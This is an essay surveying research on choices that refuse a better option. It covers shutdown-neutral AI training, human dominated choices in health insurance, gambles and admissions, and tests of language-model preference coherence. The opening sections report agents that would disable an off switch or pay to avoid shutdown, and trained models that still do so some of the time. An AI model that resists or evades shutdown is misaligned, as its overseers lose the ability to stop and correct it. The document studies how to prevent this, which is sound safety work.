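| Leave the switch alone | $10 | $100 | $55 |
| Disable the switch | $9 | $99 | $90 |

An agent that maximises average earnings disables the switch. Thornley's agent leaves the switch alone because it compares only results of the same length, and disabling the switch costs $1 at both lengths. It turns down an average gain of $35, as its designers want.

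The step from choosing at random to never paying for a longer life needs further assumptions. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) compare an agent that chooses at random but pays for a longer life to a person who tosses a coin to make a decision, then pays to bias the coin. Their proof also uses Negative Dominance, which they expect capable agents to satisfy. If Francis and Gustafsson are right about the job offers, a sensible agent might not satisfy it. Thornley and colleagues also suggest training agents directly to have the pattern of preferences that the proof is meant to establish.

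### Training agents to ignore the sweetener

Thornley and colleagues first tested the idea on simple agents that collected coins on a small grid. In one layout, a run ended after four moves unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The agent could reach a coin worth 3 in the longer run, but no coin worth more than 2 in the shorter one.

Each agent played the same grid 64 times in a row without remembering earlier rounds. The researchers reduced its reward for a length it had chosen often and increased the reward for one it had neglected. With two possible lengths, they multiplied the reward by 0.9 raised to the power

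N − (i − 1)/2

where i is the number of the round and N is how often the agent has already chosen that length. If it has chosen the long run three times and the short run once, the multiplier for its fifth round is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. Since the agent can't keep count, its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then collect the most valuable coins it can.

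The researchers measured neutrality on a scale from 0, for always choosing one length, to 1, for an even split. Agents with the new reward scored 0.99, and agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.20. The agents with the new reward collected 90% of the possible coin value at their chosen length, compared with 94% for the others.

These rewards also divided the value of each coin by the most the agent could earn at that length, which removed much of the advantage of a longer run. In another test, the researchers omitted this division and varied the value of one length's coin from a hundredth to a hundred times that of the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other, but an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time still scores 0.5. These agents resisted moderate sweetening but fell well short of Thornley's ideal of ignoring sweetening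 of any size.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved on to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. On grids they had not seen in training, the new agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality. They also collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available at their chosen length than conventionally trained agents did, depending on the training algorithm. An expanded account of the same title reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained them on 2,048 questions, each offering a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run, then tested them on 500 questions about new kinds of task. Before training, Qwen gave the long runs a probability of 99.5% and Llama gave them 79%. Afterwards, both probabilities were within two percentage points of 50%, and the models almost never chose a bad run of either length.

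Another 500 questions resembled the choice about the off switch. The model could make a longer run more likely, which raised its average score but lowered its score at each run length.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

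This result is encouraging, because the training had included no questions about changing the chance of shutdown. More random answers couldn't explain the result, since they would have pushed Llama's 42% up towards 50%. But a probability of 23% or 30% is still high for something the models should never do, and both models are far weaker than today's best.

Both models turned down a higher average score in the main test. The researchers also tested them when extending the run improved the score at every length, where Thornley's theory gives the agent no reason to refuse. Qwen favoured extending the run, as it should, but Llama remained reluctant. Llama therefore seems to have learned partly to avoid influencing shutdown, and not just to avoid giving up score to influence it.

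Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the intended behaviour itself. In his example, an agent can press a button that extends a run from two steps to five, which lets it collect more coins. A neutral agent presses the button half the time, and would still press it only half the time if the longer run offered a thousand coins. He compares its reasoning to that of someone who refuses to pay tax because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off with the money. Both ignore how their choice affects which outcome they get.

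Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss. The loss matters most when the agent controls how long it runs, as it does on the grid. A user who wants more coins can leave the agent on, and neutrality doesn't stop it from working well in the time she gives it. An agent that chose to run longer to collect a thousand coins would also have a reason to resist shutdown whenever it expected to collect that many. Whether preventing this resistance is worth the lost coins depends on how likely capable agents are to resist in the first place, and Thorstad thinks existing arguments and experiments have not shown that they would resist when it mattered most.

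## Picking a dominated health plan: refusals that are mistakes

Many people who buy health insurance choose a worse plan without the kind of reason that made the earlier refusals reasonable. Someone who can't rank two careers can turn down the one with a small raise without contradicting herself, and the Mysore typists had a reason to want a contract that could only pay them less.

In *Choose to Lose*, Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) studied the health plan choices of 23,894 employees at a large American firm. The firm offered many plans that differed only in their premium, which is the price of the plan itself, and in how they split medical costs between the employee and the insurer. The deductible is the amount an employee must pay in medical bills each year before the insurer contributes. Plans with lower deductibles had such high premiums that nearly all of them were dominated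 by an otherwise identical plan with a high deductible.

### Paying $600 to save $400

Suppose an employee is choosing between two health plans. One has a $1,000 premium and a $1,000 deductible, and the other has a $1,600 premium and a $500 deductible. Under both, she pays 20% of her bills above the deductible, and the insurer pays everything once she has spent $3,000 on bills.

| Medical bills in the year | Total cost with the $1,000 deductible | Total cost with the $500 deductible |
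|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,200 |
| $5,000 | $2,800 | $3,000 |
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $4,600 |

The lower deductible costs $600 more and saves at most $400, because the employee still pays 20% of the $500 no longer subject to the deductible. If she is very ill, it saves her nothing, since she reaches the $3,000 limit under either plan. Cautious and risk-seeking employees should therefore both choose the higher deductible, whatever they expect to happen to their health. But a brochure that lists only premiums and deductibles makes the choice look like a trade-off, so an employee has to add up her costs to see that one plan is worse in every case.

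More than half of the employees chose a dominated plan, and their overspending came to 24% of their premiums. Low-income employees were more likely to choose a dominated plan, and most employees did not switch to a better plan the following year.

An employee with no savings might have a reason to choose the lower deductible. Premiums come out of her pay a little at a time, while a hospital bill could arrive in January. In the example, the more expensive plan would reduce that bill by up to $400 but cost her an extra $50 every month. It works like a very expensive loan that she pays for even if she stays healthy, but she may have no other way to borrow. This could explain why low-income employees chose dominated plans more often, though so could a poorer understanding of insurance.

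Bhargava and colleagues tested several explanations by asking people to choose between imaginary plans. People made similar choices from far simpler menus, so the length of the firm's menu was not the main problem. Most of the choices didn't come from an informed preference for low deductibles either. People understood insurance poorly and relied on crude ideas about health risk and price instead of comparing what each plan would cost them. For example, someone who thinks sick people need a low deductible will choose the $1,600 plan if she expects to be ill, although it costs a very ill person $600 more. Because the choices were hypothetical, nobody had a real bill to pay in January, so these experiments can't rule out the cash-flow reason for every employee. But they make it an unlikely explanation for most.

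Other firms also offer dominated plans. Liu and Sydnor's *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans* uses survey data on American firms that offered both a high-deductible plan and a lower-deductible one, and estimates that the high-deductible plan dominated the other at roughly half of them. An employee may assume that her employer wouldn't offer a plan that nobody should buy, much as the hiker assumed that the shop stocked rucksacks of useful sizes, but at many firms she would be wrong.

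### Showing people their own violations

An employee who saw the table of costs and immediately asked to change plans would be treating her first choice as a mistake. Researchers have used the same idea to test whether people who violate an axiom of rational choice want to follow it.

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage, who helped develop the standard theory of choice under risk, to choose between imaginary gambles, and Savage's answers violated his own theory. In the best-known version of the problem, someone draws one of 100 tickets.

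| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, riskier | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, riskier | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people take the safer gamble in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. This violates the independence axiom, under which any part that two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. Within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same under both gambles, so only the first 11 tickets should matter, and their payoffs are the same in both choices. Savage accepted this argument, changed his answer and said he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable because only the first choice offers a million dollars for certain.

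Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky put the question to 29 people in 1974, also with imaginary money. People who violated the axiom then read Savage's argument against their choice, and people who followed it read Allais's argument against theirs. When they all chose again, few changed their minds, and violating the axiom remained the most common pattern.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which axioms they wanted to follow before testing whether they followed them. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw the axioms as rules about coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, a participant could let it determine a choice or make the choice herself. She then made 33 choices between actual gambles, which the researchers had picked because people often violate the axioms when choosing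 between them. Finally, she saw each conflict between her choices and a rule she had selected. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or change neither. Any of these decisions could determine her pay.

| Rule | Selected the rule | Violations resolved by changing choices | Violations resolved by dropping the rule | Violations left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction consistency | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
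| Transitivity | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules tested | about 85% | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining cases, participants either dropped the rule and also changed their choices, or changed their choices but still violated the rule. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in just under half of all conflicts. When they settled a conflict in favor of either the rule or their original choices, they sided with the rule 79% of the time.

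Wanting to follow a rule did not help people follow it. People who had selected a rule violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not selected it, a difference that could be due to chance.

A gamble dominates another if, for every sum of money, it gives at least as good a chance of winning more than that sum. Choosing the dominant gamble was the most popular rule, yet 85% of the people who selected it violated it at least once, and they corrected these violations less often than violations of any other rule. They may not have been able to see that they had broken it. Suppose one gamble pays $20 with a 90% chance, $4 with a 5% chance and $3 with a 5% chance. Another pays $20 with an 85% chance, $18 with a 5% chance and $3 with a 10% chance. The first is better because it replaces the 5% chance of $18 with $20, and half of the 10% chance of $3 with $4. But the second seems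 attractive because it has two large prizes and only one small one. The rules whose violations people corrected least often all involved combining probabilities.

### What a change of mind proves

People might change their choices just because a researcher has pointed out a conflict. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered reversed rules, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". Only about one participant in ten selected a typical reversed rule. But when those participants later resolved a conflict between the absurd rule and their choices, they changed their choices to fit the rule 36% of the time. Some people will apparently change their choices to fit any rule they have accepted, though this can't account for the much higher rate of 79% for the real axioms.

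An online version with 500 people, which tested only independence and its reverse, gives more reason for doubt. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, and to fit the reversed axiom in 31%. Among people who scored above average on a test of reflective thinking, about as many conflicts ended with the axiom dropped (30%) as with the choices changed (27%). People with lower scores tended to side with the axiom. So when people revise their choices to fit independence, that is weak evidence that they had made a mistake.

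This also makes the disagreement with Slovic and Tversky smaller than it appears. They tested only a form of independence, and in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, when people's choices conflicted with that axiom, they changed them only a third of the time. The strongest evidence of mistakes comes from contraction consistency and transitivity, which Slovic and Tversky did not test.

The way researchers present an axiom could matter too. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both methods as involving some sort of "preaching". Slovic and Tversky gave people an argument about the gambles in front of them, while Nielsen and Rehbeck asked them to approve a general rule. People can easily approve a rule about coloured circles without thinking of the cases where they would reject it. The guest who never takes the largest slice of cake would probably accept contraction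 consistency in this form, then violate it when choosing a slice. If shown the conflict, she could reasonably say that the rule was too simple.

A refusal to revise is just as hard to interpret. A person may refuse because she stands by her choice or because she is tired. In a version of the experiment where people paid $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, they left 33% of conflicts unrevised at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Even a sincere revision doesn't always show which choice was the mistake. If the canteen customer sees that she has chosen A++ over A, A over B and B over A++, she can break the cycle by changing any one of the three choices.

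### Different answers on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether someone who answers the same question differently on two occasions has made a slip at least once. They repeated some questions far apart, so that a person could have forgotten her earlier answer or changed her mind. They repeated others one after another and announced the repetitions in advance. *Deliberately Stochastic*, a theoretical paper on such varying choices, reports that people faced the same question three times in a row. A large majority varied their answers in both conditions, and those who did so in one tended to do so in the other.

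If someone answers a question and then immediately answers it differently, forgetting can't explain the change. She seems to want a mixture of A and B. If the experimenter will pick one of her three answers at random and pay her accordingly, choosing A twice and B once gives her a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B.

The standard theory gives her no reason to want this. If A is worth 9 to her and B is worth 6, the mixture is worth

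⅔ × 9 + ⅓ × 6 = 8,

which is less than she would get by answering A every time. Mixing can never beat the better option on this theory, and can only match it when the two are equal. But someone who can't rank A and B may like to spread her bets, and so may someone who would regret having staked everything on the wrong one. *Deliberately Stochastic* also cites evidence from Germany, where the central university admissions system required applicants to submit more than one ranking, and some applicants seem to have randomised between them.

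Researchers still disagree about how much of this variation is deliberate. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) found the same persistent variation and could not explain it by the difficulty of the questions or by mental load. People varied their answers more when prominent features of the gambles, such as the chances of very good and very bad outcomes, pulled in different directions. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), a survey of earlier work, reports that people who like to randomise in one area, such as gambles, also tend to do so in others, such as choices about time. However, Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* used an experiment to separate the main explanations, and attributes most mixing to randomness in people's choices and only a small share to incomplete preferences and a real taste for mixtures.

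Even if all the variation in people's choices were deliberate, that would excuse only some inconsistencies. A person may have a reason to alternate between soup and salad, which are good in different ways. But if she likes bread and coffee and they come free with the soup, she gains nothing by sometimes having the soup without them. Variation between A++ and A is therefore better evidence of error than variation between A++ and B.

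### Declining a funded place

In Hungary, university applicants send a central office a list of courses in order of preference. They can list the same course as two separate entries, one with a tuition waiver and one without. In *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023) found that 11% of applicants passed up a free chance of a waiver.

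The system fills places by deferred acceptance. Each applicant first applies to the top entry on her list. Every course provisionally keeps its best applicants, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to their next entry, where they can displace weaker applicants that course was holding. This continues until there are no more applications to make.

Suppose an economics course turns out to require 450 points for a funded place and 400 for an unfunded one. An applicant who lists the funded place first and the unfunded one second gets the waiver if she has 460 points. If she has 420, she misses the funded place and gets the unfunded one, just as she would have if she had listed it alone. Unfunded places are awarded by score, regardless of where applicants rank them, so asking for the waiver can't hurt her chances of admission.

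Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these dominated choices changed the result, costing the applicants an average of $6,600. The other applicants would not have received the waiver anyway.

An applicant who doesn't understand the procedure may think that asking for a funded place wastes an entry or makes her look less committed to the unfunded one. She will then leave out the funded place if she thinks she is unlikely to get a waiver. Consistent with this, dominated choices were more common when the expected loss was smaller, and Shorrer and Sóvágó (2024) found that applicants made more of them when waivers became harder to win. In an earlier draft, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, they report that the rate of such choices quadrupled after a reform made some courses' waivers more selective.

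But even an applicant who understands the procedure might leave out a waiver she is unlikely to get, because she doesn't want to hope for it and be disappointed. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2022), in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, argue that such choices may be partly intentional. In their account, people compare what they get with what they expected, and falling short hurts more than exceeding expectations by the same amount pleases.

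A simple version of this idea shows why the size of the chance matters. Suppose a waiver is worth 10 to an applicant who will get the unfunded place if she misses it. If she applies, her chance of the waiver is p, and she judges each result against what she might have got instead. Every unit of gain adds 1 to her satisfaction, and every unit of loss subtracts 3. Applying for the waiver is then worth

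10p + 10p(1 − p) − 30p(1 − p).

The first term is the waiver itself, the second is the pleasure of winning when she might have lost, and the third is the disappointment of losing when she might have won. With a 10% chance, the total is 1 + 0.9 − 2.7 = −0.8, so she does better to leave the waiver off her list. With an 80% chance, it is 8 + 1.6 − 4.8 = 4.8, so she should apply. Applying is the better choice whenever her chance is above 50%.

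*Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) works out when this kind of loss aversion makes it best to submit an untruthful ranking. It also concludes that students who are more loss averse or less confident than their peers end up with worse places. If so, the fear of disappointment could make some students miss out on a place they would have been happy to accept.

Confusion and fear of disappointment would both lead people to give up small chances more readily than large ones, so we can't tell from the Hungarian reform which was at work. Dreyfuss and colleagues reanalyzed data from experiments in which participants ranked prizes and a computer let them pick in random order. A model with ordinary levels of loss aversion fitted the choices better than one without it. This makes deliberate avoidance more credible, but it doesn't rule out confusion, because the model without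 loss aversion doesn't represent people who misunderstand the rules.

An admissions office could test whether applicants forgo a chance at a waiver out of confusion or fear of disappointment by considering everyone unless they opt out, and explaining that opting out cannot improve their chances of an unfunded place. Confused applicants should then stay in, while those who fear disappointment would still have a reason to opt out. Based on the Hungarian figures, those who opted out would give up roughly $800 to $1,200 each on average, which some people might knowingly pay to avoid getting their hopes up.

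## Testing language models with graded options

Each Hungarian applicant submitted a single list, so researchers couldn't see whether she would pass up the waiver again under slightly different conditions. Researchers can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times, switching the order of the options and slightly improving one of them, and look for inconsistency directly.

Researchers usually test language models' preferences with forced choices. They describe two outcomes, ask which one the model would prefer, and tell it to reply with a single letter. In these studies, a model "prefers" an outcome if it picks that outcome more often than the other.

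### The claim that coherent values emerge

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put forced choices to 23 language models. Their 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and they asked about each pair they selected 20 times, ten times in each order. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain each model's choices. Every outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model picks x over y is

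P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between the two utilities into a probability. When the gap equals the square root in the denominator, the model should pick x 84% of the time.

The utilities correctly predicted GPT-4o's choice in 92.0% of the pairs that Mazeika and colleagues had held back for testing, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Predictions tended to be more accurate for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = 0.76). Cycles were also rarer in larger models. Tossing a coin for every choice would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but for the largest models the chance was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop coherent values as they grow.

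But cycles can become rarer without any change in the ranking. Suppose a model ranks x above y and y above z, but picks x over y and y over z only 60% of the time each, and x over z 70% of the time. Its three choices will form a cycle about 22% of the time. If the 60% figures rise to 90% and the 70% figure rises to 95%, cycles fall to 5%, although the ranking is the same. The model has only become more decisive, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive.

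Ajayi and colleagues object that fitting utilities to a fixed set of choices is too easy. This understates the earlier result, because random answers failed the same test. But the outcomes in the held-back pairs had also appeared in other pairs, so the equation already had a utility for each of them. The equation could not predict how a model would treat a new outcome, such as an improved version of an old one.

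### One hundred ladders

In their June 2026 study, Ajayi and colleagues therefore tested better and worse versions of the same outcomes. They arranged these in value ladders, each a set of seven statements that differ in the degree of one valuable property. Step 4 is the original outcome, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the three worse versions and three better ones. The researchers revised 35 of the ladders. In one ladder, the original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. Step 1 is a faint flicker of contentment, step 3 is mild, low-key happiness, and step 7 is happiness more intense than the person has ever felt.

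The researchers compared each of the seven steps in 100 ladders with 30 fixed statements. A model should pick a higher step over a fixed statement at least as often as it picks a lower one over the same statement. For each pairing, the researchers asked the model to choose 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often it picked the ladder's statement. The results for a ladder's seven steps against one fixed statement form a curve, which is strictly monotone if it never falls from one step to the next. A curve of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 passes, but it would fail if the fifth value were 0.48, because that is lower than the fourth. Each model gave about 420,000 answers, which produced 3,000 curves.

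The study tested ten models, six of them with reasoning both on and off, for 16 configurations in total. When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Yet on average only 59.5% of their curves never fell, and this share ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. The last column below gives the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend, which a curve can have even if it sometimes falls.

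| Model | Reasoning | Better step picked | Curves that never fell | Curves with an upward trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | on | 97.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | off | 98.6% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | on | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | on | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
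| GPT-5.4 Mini | off | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | on | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | off | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | off | 95.9% | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | off | not measured | 10.1% | 87.4% |

In an example from Ajayi and colleagues' slides, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between saving one alligator from death and each step of the happiness ladder. The probability that it chose happiness fell twice, from step 3 to step 4 and from step 6 to step 7. At the first fall, the model was less likely to choose a person's happiness than the same person's mild, low-key happiness. This may be because step 4 is a short, plain sentence, while the steps on either side describe the feeling in detail, and the model may be responding to the detail. Every ladder has an original statement at step 4, so the same thing could happen on other ladders.

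Turning reasoning on helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4. Nano, the smallest, gained 32.9 percentage points, Mini gained 20.2 and the standard model gained 17.3. Opus 4.6 gained only 4.1 points, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid lost 8.8. With reasoning on, the GPT-5.4 models could use at most 150 or 200 tokens (pieces of words), while Opus 4.6 and GLM-4.5 Hybrid could use up to 3,000.

Within the GPT-5.4 family, Mini scored higher on coherence than the larger standard model, with reasoning on or off. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent. They didn't test this, and three models from one company are weak evidence for it. Newer models have been released since the study, so its scores may not describe the best models available now.

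### Which exceptions the screening could catch

Ajayi and colleagues say they screened out the unusual cases in which a coherent chooser might refuse A++. They began with 510 outcomes in 30 categories and removed the categories that didn't suit a ladder. They dropped books, films and games because more time spent on them brings diminishing returns, jobs because people disagree about what makes one better, and legal rights for AI systems because a right is either granted or not.

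They also removed 35 individual outcomes, including all 17 about receiving money, from $1 to $100 million, because they wanted each ladder to vary in quality or intensity, not just in quantity. But money would have been a good test, because satiation is rarely a reason to refuse a larger sum.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged the remaining 146 ladders in three tests. In the first, it compared steps in pairs, and 123 ladders passed because it picked the intended step at least 95% of the time. In the second, it put each ladder's seven shuffled steps in order and got 109 ladders exactly right. The third, a property audit, looked for steps that changed something besides the intended property. GPT-5.5 gave ten verdicts on each of the six moves between adjacent steps. Nine ladders passed, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ladders at this stage, so at least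 91 of the final 100 had an inconclusive audit.

An inconclusive result is weak evidence against a ladder, because passing was very hard. All six moves had to pass, and the significance test required at least nine favourable verdicts out of ten for each. If the judge approved a faultless move 90% of the time, only 16% of faultless ladders would pass. Failing was also hard. A ladder failed only if at least four of its moves each received ten unfavourable verdicts out of ten, so it could stay in the study even if the judge rejected three of its moves every time.

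Comparing steps directly should catch some of the exceptions. If a model thought a higher step offered too much, or suspected a hidden drawback, it would probably prefer the lower step when it saw both. The models rarely preferred the lower step, so satiation and suspicion are unlikely to explain most of the falls.

The direct comparisons can't detect unranked options, because GPT-5.5 wasn't given the fixed statements. A model might rank all seven degrees of happiness correctly but be unable to rank ten minutes of happiness against an alligator's life. Ajayi and colleagues cite Hare for the principle that an improved A should still beat B, but his two-box puzzle starts with someone for whom a small improvement doesn't settle the choice.

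The models also did not always rank the steps in the intended order. Fifteen configurations compared the steps of all 100 ladders, giving 1,500 combinations of model and ladder. The model picked the step intended as better every time in 817 of these, and made at least one choice against the intended order in the other 683. Some of the falls in those 683 may therefore reflect the model's own ranking.

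The ranking test presents the steps side by side, while the other test presents them one at a time, much as Hsee's students saw the dinner sets. A model may therefore rank all the steps correctly, putting step 5 above step 4, but still misjudge each one against an alligator. This would be an error, but one that people make too. The study did not test people on the ladders, so we don't know how close to 100% they would score.

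### Flat curves and coin tosses

A flat curve can pass the test, which only requires that the curve never falls. Sometimes a flat curve is right. If B is the end of world poverty, a model should choose it over ten minutes of happiness, however intense. But a model that ignores the improvement altogether also produces a flat curve, and the measure gives both models the same score.

Position bias, or favouring an option because of where it appears, can also produce a flat curve. If a model always picks the first option, it chooses the ladder's statement in exactly half of the 20 trials at every step, so the curve passes. Mazeika and colleagues found that models sometimes behave this way when they seem to be indifferent. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it gave the same letter in both orders. When they changed the sum to $10,000 or $1,000, it chose the same option in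 both orders.

A model could express the same indifference by tossing a fair coin on each trial. With 20 independent tosses at each of seven steps, its curve would almost always fall somewhere, so the model would pass only about 0.2% of the time. Two equally indifferent models could therefore have pass rates of 100% and 0.2%.

Flat curves seem to affect the results in the table. Opus 4.6 with reasoning looks most coherent on one measure, with the most curves that never fell (80.1%), but it responded least clearly to the improvements, with the fewest curves that had a significant upward trend (58.0%). At least 22% of its curves must therefore have never fallen but also lacked a significant upward trend. Across all 16 configurations, the correlation between the two measures is about −0.5.

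GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict text, probably had the opposite problem. Ajayi and colleagues scored it from the probabilities it gave to each answer. Probabilities rarely tie exactly, so a nearly level stretch of a curve often contains a tiny fall, where another model's repeated answers would tie and pass. The researchers write in their appendix that the base model had a strong trend in the wrong direction. But their trend test checked only for upward trends and found them in 87.4% of the model's curves, so small falls are a better explanation for its failures.

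In their slides, Ajayi and colleagues say the base model's low score strongly supports the view that base models are mixtures of many possible characters. But if every character ranks step 5 above step 4, the share choosing the ladder's statement can't drop from step 4 to step 5, except by chance. The low score would support their view only if the characters disagreed about the order of the steps.

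Many of the falls may not form a preference cycle either. If a model chooses step 4 over B 95% of the time and step 5 over B 85% of the time, the curve counts as a failure, but the model still prefers both steps to B. A cycle in its usual choices would require the curve to drop from above 50% to below it. The published scores don't separate these reversals from other falls.

### Trends, predictions and decisive answers

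Ajayi and colleagues anticipate the objection that strict monotonicity is too demanding, since a curve fails if it has a single small dip. They reply that the models clearly did respond to the steps. On average, 77.2% of curves had a significant upward trend, and the steps helped predict held-out choices.

For the prediction test, the researchers fitted an equation to 80% of each ladder's combinations of step and fixed statement, then applied it to the rest. When they compared a trial in which the model chose the ladder's statement with one in which it didn't, the equation gave the first a higher probability of that choice about 91.8% of the time. This fell to 66.4% when they shuffled the step numbers, which is still above 50% because some fixed statements are harder to beat than others.

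This test does not favour the models that look most coherent. Using the real steps instead of shuffled ones improved the prediction by about 20 points for both Opus 4.6 with reasoning (from 75.7% to 96.1%) and the base model (from 59.2% to 79.4%), even though one had the highest monotonicity score and the other had the lowest.

The trend and prediction results are good evidence that models notice improvements. A coherent but noisy chooser would also produce curves that have a clear trend and still fall somewhere, so these falls don't establish the real failure of coherence that Ajayi and colleagues infer from them. Suppose a model's true chance of picking the ladder's statement is 50% at one step and 55% at the next. With 20 independent answers at each step, the observed share would fall about 32% of the time. The study's appendix describes two checks for this, one that resamples the answers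 and one that counts only falls too large to be due to chance, but the results tables include neither.

Their other reply is that the answers were decisive. Models usually chose the same statement in nearly all 20 trials, whereas an undecided model should split its answers about evenly. But the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to 0. At that setting, a model gives its most likely answer almost every time, so one that leans towards a statement by 51% to 49% will look as decisive as one that leans by 99% to 1%.

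Repeats at temperature 0 are also not independent, so 20 trials, ten in each order, may contain little more information than two. Counting them all separately can make a trend look far more certain than it is. Suppose a model always picks B, except that at step 7, the top step, it picks the ladder's statement in one of the two orders. Counting 20 trials per step gives ten such choices, all at the top step, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a trend. But if we count two answers per step, there is only one such choice, and it would fall on the top step by chance one time in seven.

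Low temperature also helps the paper's case in one way, because it removes most of the random variation between repeats, so many of the falls would probably appear again if someone reran the test. But each step has only one wording, and a repeatable fall could come from an odd phrase as easily as from the model's values. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities changed little when they altered the punctuation, rephrased the question or translated it into other languages. But those utilities covered hundreds of very different outcomes, and small shifts matter more when the test depends on the order of options that differ only slightly.

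### Whether noise would be even across topics

Ajayi and colleagues also argue that noise alone would have spread the falls evenly over the topics. Instead, with reasoning off, an average of 68% of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 38% of those about personal freedom. With reasoning on, the figures were 89% and 39%. The researchers suggest that the models are reproducing disagreements in their training data, since people argue more about freedom and religion than about saving animals.

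But the same amount of noise can have very different effects. A true rise from 50% to 55% appears as a fall about 32% of the time, while a rise from 30% to 70% does so less than 1% of the time. A topic whose ladders have widely spaced steps will therefore look more coherent than one whose steps are close together. Topics can also differ in how often the fixed statement is so good or so bad that the curve is flat.

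The comparison also depends on very few ladders for some topics. Four are about life and species, three are about personal freedom and one is about religion, while 29 are about American politics. Each model's score on religion comes from 30 curves that all share the same seven statements, so one badly written step could lower most of them. Ajayi and colleagues observe that reasoning helped least on the topics where models were least coherent. Their example is GPT-5.4's rise on religion from 7% to 10%, or from two of the 30 curves to three.

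Their explanation could still be right, and it would fit a model with no settled ranking of religious and secular goods. But noise could also produce uneven results, and there are too few ladders to show much about whole topics.

### Models that had to do the task

In both studies, the model only had to say which outcome it preferred. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. In one experiment, the models picked which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from Quora. In another, they chose between work assignments from GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers cut off the work assignments after 300 tokens, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

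The models shared some clear preferences. They preferred explaining a concept to recommending a product, and they avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Another experiment offered two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. An evaluator who assumed that one length was always better would therefore misread some of their choices.

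Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that cycles became rarer as models became more capable. For the Quora questions, the correlation between the frequency of cycles and a general index of capability was −0.67. Six other measures of capability gave similar correlations, between −0.64 and −0.82. More capable models also had stronger preferences, so part of the trend may come from decisiveness rather than a better-ordered ranking.

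Position bias is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues put the options in random order and counted cycles in the raw choices. A model that always picks the first option would choose between the tasks at random, and a quarter of its sets of three choices would form cycles. Some models came close to this. On the work assignments, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 257 to 1 when the tasks were equally attractive.

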